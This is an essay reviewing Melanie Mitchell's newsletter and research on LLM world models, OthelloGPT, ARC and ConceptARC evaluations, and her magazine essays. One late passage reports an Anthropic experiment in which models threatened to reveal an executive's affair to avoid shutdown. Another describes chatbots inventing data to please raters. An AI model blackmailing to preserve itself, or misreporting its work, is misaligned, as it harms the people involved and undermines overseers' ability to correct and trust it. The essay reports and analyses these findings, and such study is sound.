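In mid-2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had created studied how OthelloGPT computes the state of the board. Mitchell describes their blog post, "OthelloGPT Learned a Bag Of Heuristics". The students agreed that the activations encode the board, but reported that the network computes it with many separate rules about small areas. One neuron applies the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "yours". Another applies the rule that if B4 does not come before A4 in the list of moves, B4 is empty. Individual rules are sometimes wrong, and some contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right board.

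Mitchell compares this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions quite well by adding circles to circles. If the students are right, she argues, OthelloGPT has nothing like a person's general idea of the game and could not adapt to a 10×10 board. She suspects that people form abstract models partly because they can't memorise thousands of tiny rules and so have to find the general one. She concludes that there is not yet strong evidence that LLMs have abstract world models. There is some evidence for such models in networks trained on narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes, but these networks may also work mainly through bags of heuristics.

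I would not lean too heavily on Ptolemy here.

OthelloGPT still uses its encoded board to choose moves, even though the students found that it computes that board from hundreds of clumsy rules. It would also fail the 10×10 test however well it had learned the game, because it has no symbols for the extra squares. A fairer test would give it a little training on a new task and check whether it uses the board it already encodes.

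*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) comes close to that test. The researchers trained Othello models a little more on small sets of new, randomly generated outputs and looked at how the models extended the pattern. Different series of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that relies on the position should treat them alike. These models did not do so reliably, although nearly all the moves they had learned to produce were legal. This supports Mitchell's doubt about abstraction better than the students' findings about neurons do, because it tests what a model can do with its knowledge.

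Other work since her post is more favourable to world models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* repeated the exercise with seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that they could learn where the squares lie on the board, in some cases with up to 99% accuracy. On Andreas's scale, though, knowing the layout amounts to having a map. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a network that first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The paper also searches for neurons that follow specific rules, which is compatible with the network having a board model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further than Mitchell in treating OthelloGPT as having learned a hidden model of both the rules and the board. There is now good evidence that the network encodes the board and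 uses it. Researchers still disagree about how far that knowledge carries over to anything else and what a network trained on one game can tell us about LLMs.

### Do the examples go out of date?

One objection to Mitchell's method is that the failures she picks soon disappear. A reader of *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* gave GPT-4 the prompt she had used for the MBA question, and it answered correctly every time. Another reader suspected that OpenAI had added such rewordings to the training data. That is possible, but it is more likely that GPT-4 was better at this sort of question, because its main training data ended in September 2021, well over a year before her post.

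The same thing happened when a reader gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the kiwi problem from her Yale Review essay, and the model solved it. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. That detail is meant to tempt the solver into subtracting five, but size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The model also solved the problem when the reader changed the description of the five kiwis, so it had not merely memorised the wording, though the reader kept the numbers the same.

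Mitchell argued in *Science* in 2023 that a fixed example can't show how well a model generalises. A famous example may end up in the training data, and a model that solves it may still fail on the next variation. She drew on the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who wants AI researchers to follow psychologists who study children by giving several versions of each question and also varying the concept behind it. Her example was a test of whether GPT-4 understands false beliefs. In one task, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn, and GPT-4 correctly said that she would expect chocolate. It solved nearly all of 40 such tasks. But other researchers varied the tasks systematically and concluded that GPT-4 and similar models relied on "shallow heuristics".

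Mitchell has done this kind of experiment herself, with Martha Lewis. They altered analogy puzzles, for instance by inventing new alphabets out of symbols, and compared GPT models with people. She told the Santa Fe Institute that people could still solve the puzzles, while the models "found that a lot more difficult". Results like this are far better evidence than the reworded MBA question because they can show a pattern of failure and include a comparison with people.

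The reply works against anyone who treats a solved example as proof of understanding or a failed one as proof of its absence, including Mitchell when she relies on a failed example. Systematic tests don't always favour the sceptic. When researchers wrote 1,250 new school-level arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark, some models scored almost 10% lower on the new set. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, so they had evidently learned something that carried over to new problems of the same kind.

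The reply could also become impossible to refute, since a sceptic can always ask for one more variation. Mitchell avoids this in the Othello post, where she objected to a particular weakness in the evidence and dropped the objection when someone removed that weakness. An argument about brittleness also needs to state in advance what would answer it, such as how many variations a model must solve and how closely its score must match people's scores on the same test.

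## How does the newsletter connect with Mitchell's research and magazine writing?

Mitchell uses the newsletter to explain her research group's experiments, and the group has studied a question she first raised there. In December 2024 she asked in a post whether an OpenAI model with a very high score on ARC was using the kind of abstraction the puzzles call for. Ten months later she posted about her group's experiment on that question. Her magazine writing is usually more general, and her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review does not mention ARC.

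### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet published ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet assumed that this takes only the basic knowledge people have from early childhood, about objects, small numbers and simple geometry. The grids have up to ten colours, which researchers usually write as digits from 0 to 9 when they give the puzzles to a language model.

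Here is a made-up puzzle, much smaller than most real ones:

| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First example | red, red, grey, red, red (2 2 5 2 2) | grey (5) |
| Second example | blue, yellow, pink (1 4 6) | yellow (4) |
| Test | pink, blue, yellow (6 1 4) | ? |

Most people would say the rule is to keep the middle square, so the answer is blue. But a stranger rule also fits both examples. It picks the colour that appears least often or, if several tie, the one among them with the second-lowest number. In the first example, only grey appears once. In the second, all three colours appear once, and yellow has the second-lowest number, 4. On the test row, this rule wrongly gives yellow again. A solver could therefore get both examples right without noticing that the answer is the middle square.

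### ConceptARC

Mitchell's group was checking for this problem before the newsletter began. In *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, Odouard and Mitchell (2022) took the program that had come second in a 2020 ARC competition and picked puzzles it had solved, including one with a rule like "move all objects to the red boundary". They wrote new puzzles about the same concepts. The program had solved 19% of the competition's hidden puzzles. It solved 29% of the new puzzles about top and bottom but only 8% of those about boundaries.

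Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) built a larger version of this test in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten puzzles by hand for each. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. They kept the puzzles easy for people because the original ARC was hard enough to hide differences between programs. A solver that handles most of the puzzles about a concept probably grasps that concept, since one shortcut is unlikely to work on all of them.

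In these now-dated results, people solved an average of 91% of the test grids across the 16 concepts, the winner of the 2020 competition 51%, the runner-up 28% and GPT-4 19%. All had three guesses per grid; on first guesses alone, people's accuracy was 73%. The researchers excluded 67 of their 482 human participants, mostly for empty or nonsensical explanations, so the 91% describes people who were trying.

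In May 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues concluded that no AI system was close to human accuracy on ARC. This remained true for about a year and a half.

### The o3 post and the study that followed

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. On a set of 100 ARC puzzles that the organisers had kept off the internet, o3 scored 75.7% when it made six attempts at each puzzle and gave its most common answer. With 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5%. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell put the cost per puzzle at $20 with six attempts and an estimated several thousand dollars with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the cost of paying a person to solve a puzzle at about $5.

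Mitchell called the performance "quite amazing" but was uneasy about o3's methods. She had liked ARC because it was meant to be solvable with little or no practice on such puzzles, and she thought it should not need much computing either. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the public puzzles, and the higher score took an enormous amount of computing. She had called this "brute-force compute" on Bluesky but took the phrase back in the post, because the language model guides the search so that it does not try every possible answer. Chollet was more impressed and called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

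Mitchell's main question was whether o3 had found abstractions that it could use elsewhere. She suggested testing such systems on variations of a puzzle, on other puzzles about the same concept and on the same concept outside ARC.

The October 2025 post, "Do AI Reasoning Models Abstract and Reason Like Humans?", is about her group's attempt to find out. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, once as digits and once as images. Each model had to produce the answer grid and also state the rule in words. The researchers then judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. They have since revised the paper, and the revised version gives these results for models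 that could also write and run Python code:

| Solver | Right answers, text | Right answers, images | Stated the intended rule, images | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% (text) |
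| People | not tested | 73.0% | not known | about 7% (images) |

One of the real puzzles had the same rule as the made-up one above. A person wrote that the answer was the colour in the middle, and o3 said much the same. Claude gave the strange rule about the least common colours and Gemini gave a very similar one, but both got the right answer. In another puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, although the numbers are only labels.

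With images, however, the models often stated the intended rule but failed to produce the correct grid, partly because they got its size wrong. Accuracy alone therefore overstated their abilities on text and understated them on images.

The comparison with people has limits. People saw colours, so they had no numbers to sort, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar tricks if they were given digits. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers. And the rule a model states may not be the one it used to produce the grid. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, which makes it a reasonable proxy. The study is strong evidence that a high score on text can hide unintended rules, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the models.

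### Newer tests and current scores

The revised study is one of two papers that the group has at NeurIPS 2026. For the other, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to do five more things with its rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
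- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because five tests give a solver five chances to fail. A solver that passes each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. To check how much the variety of tests mattered, the researchers used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and five repeats of a single test did so in 20.2%. Variety helped, but repeating one test would have exposed most of the failures. The researchers also have no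 human scores for the five tests, so we don't know how often a person who had solved a puzzle would fail at least one.

A third paper, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging about what models learn. The team, which includes two of Mitchell's co-authors at the Santa Fe Institute, built a generator that makes new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. In 2023 Mitchell and her co-authors had doubted that a program could make varied and interesting puzzles without understanding the concepts itself. The generator avoids this problem by combining parts that people wrote, such as a layout, a way of choosing objects and an action to perform on them.

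The best openly available model the researchers tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. No model solved all ten grids of a puzzle more than 24% of the time. They also found that the models internally represented puzzles with similar operations, such as moving or recolouring objects, in similar ways, even when the rules were quite different. The models had formed abstractions, but not mainly the ones that ConceptARC is organised around, such as inside and outside.

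Scores on the official ARC benchmarks have meanwhile risen quickly. In 2025, the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original puzzles, was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% this year and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. The winning programs run offline and their code is public, which addresses some of Mitchell's complaints about o3.

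ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score for a leading model as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that the same model scored 99.9% in a different setup.

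A gap that large shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model did far better once it could keep its previous reasoning and compress a long history. Mitchell's group had similarly found that, when models worked with images, their low scores didn't reflect some of what they had worked out. Her question about how a model gets its answers is still open, but ARC scores no longer give sceptics much evidence.

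### How the outlets differ

The ARC study has appeared in a paper, a newsletter post and a magazine, each simpler than the last. The peer-reviewed paper has agreement statistics, repeated runs and long appendices. The post has a plain question as its title and is written for subscribers who may never open the paper. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine essay by a journalist who interviewed Mitchell, covers the study in a few lines. The journalist writes that the models seemed to be "gaming the system", which is too strong, since most of their right answers on text came with the intended rule.

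The same essay includes a reply from Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, that isn't in the newsletter. He says it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to argue about how they do it, and he thinks some well-known criticisms of AI reasoning apply only to obsolete models. Mitchell agrees that the method matters less in some fields, and mentions AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which is useful although nobody knows exactly how it works. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust a system when they can't easily check its answers. That seems right to me for medicine or law, but less pressing for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.

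Mitchell has more freedom in the newsletter than in a magazine. Her o3 post is about 2,500 words long, came out within three days of OpenAI's announcement, and includes footnotes, a puzzle with its answer at the end and a correction of her own wording. She can assume that regular readers already know what ARC is. A magazine piece has to explain such basics, and its editors may change even the title.

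### The *Science* columns

Mitchell's *Essays and Book Reviews* lists seven columns she wrote for *Science* between July 2023 and July 2025, in a series called "Expert Voices". The columns are short and cover broad subjects, such as artificial general intelligence, the Turing test and the metaphors people use for AI. Mitchell told subscribers that she had "a gig writing four columns a year", though she published slightly fewer. From August 2024 on, the newsletter has a matching post for every column except the one on metaphors.

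The last column in the series, "Why AI chatbots lie to us", came out on 24 July 2025. Mitchell announced it the same day in a post titled "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing", which refers readers to the column for the explanation. There she gives two main causes. The first is her usual explanation, that models play roles they have learned from their training data. The second is that companies train the models further on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers, so a model may invent data when it should admit that it has none.

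Researchers at Anthropic were more worried about the blackmail. In 2025 they let models read a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. The researchers knew of no such case in real use, but they saw the result as a warning against giving models sensitive information and the power to act with little supervision.

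Mitchell's explanation doesn't remove that worry, and her second cause arguably adds to it. If a model learns from ratings to hide its failures, the problem is how companies train all their chatbots, and removing stories about sinister robots from the training data would not fix it.

### The *Quanta* essays and interview

Mitchell's two essays for *Quanta* predate the newsletter's earliest known post. In "What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?" (December 2021), she discusses pairs of sentences that differ by one word. If someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" is full, "it" is the cup, but if they pour until "it" is empty, "it" is the bottle. Programs had learned to do well on such tests, partly through shortcuts. She argues that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine can't get this from text alone. LLMs have since become much better than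 she probably expected, which makes the second claim harder to defend than the first.

In "What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?", from December 2022, Mitchell considers the proposal that machines should learn what people want by observing them. She doubts this is enough, because a value such as kindness depends on the situation and on concepts that machines don't yet grasp. She also questions the familiar story of a superintelligent machine that ruins the world by pursuing a silly goal too literally, because in her view intelligence is not separate from goals and values in this way. People who worry about AI would answer that a system can be extremely capable and still pursue the wrong goal, and her essay doesn't rule that out.

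In her August 2026 interview for the *Quanta* podcast, Mitchell set out the six principles for testing AI from her NeurIPS lecture. Her cautionary example is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around it. She had already published the written version of the lecture in the newsletter, and she also lists a 2026 article about the principles in *AI Magazine*. In this case, subscribers could read the argument before it appeared in a journal.

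### "Jagged Intelligence"

The Yale Review essay of June 2026 is longer than the o3 post and requires much less background knowledge. Mitchell explains from scratch how a neural network learns to predict the next word, and she illustrates brittleness with the kiwi problem rather than with her own experiments. She told subscribers that the journal had rejected her own title, "The Nature of AI's Intelligence". That title would have suited the opening, where she quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski asking in 2023 what the nature of such a system's intelligence is, if it isn't human. She writes less about danger than the editors' subtitle, "The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs", suggests.

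Much of the second half is about metaphors. Mitchell thinks people too easily picture a chatbot as an individual mind, partly because its replies use "I" and partly because of the name "artificial intelligence". Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had preferred "complex information processing". Some scholars instead compare LLMs to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what others know.

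The choice of metaphor for AI also affects law and regulation. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person who reads textbooks and creates new knowledge. The Yale Review essay points out that this defence would not work if AI were seen as a library. A government might regulate AI like a medical device if it sees it as a new tool, but try to limit its computing power if it sees it as an agent that could "go rogue".

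The library is a poor comparison for a system that can prove a theorem nobody had proved before. Markets and bureaucracies are better comparisons because they produce results that none of their members planned, and can do serious harm without having a mind. One reader of the newsletter notice liked Simon and Newell's name for the field so much that they proposed "CIP formerly known as AI".
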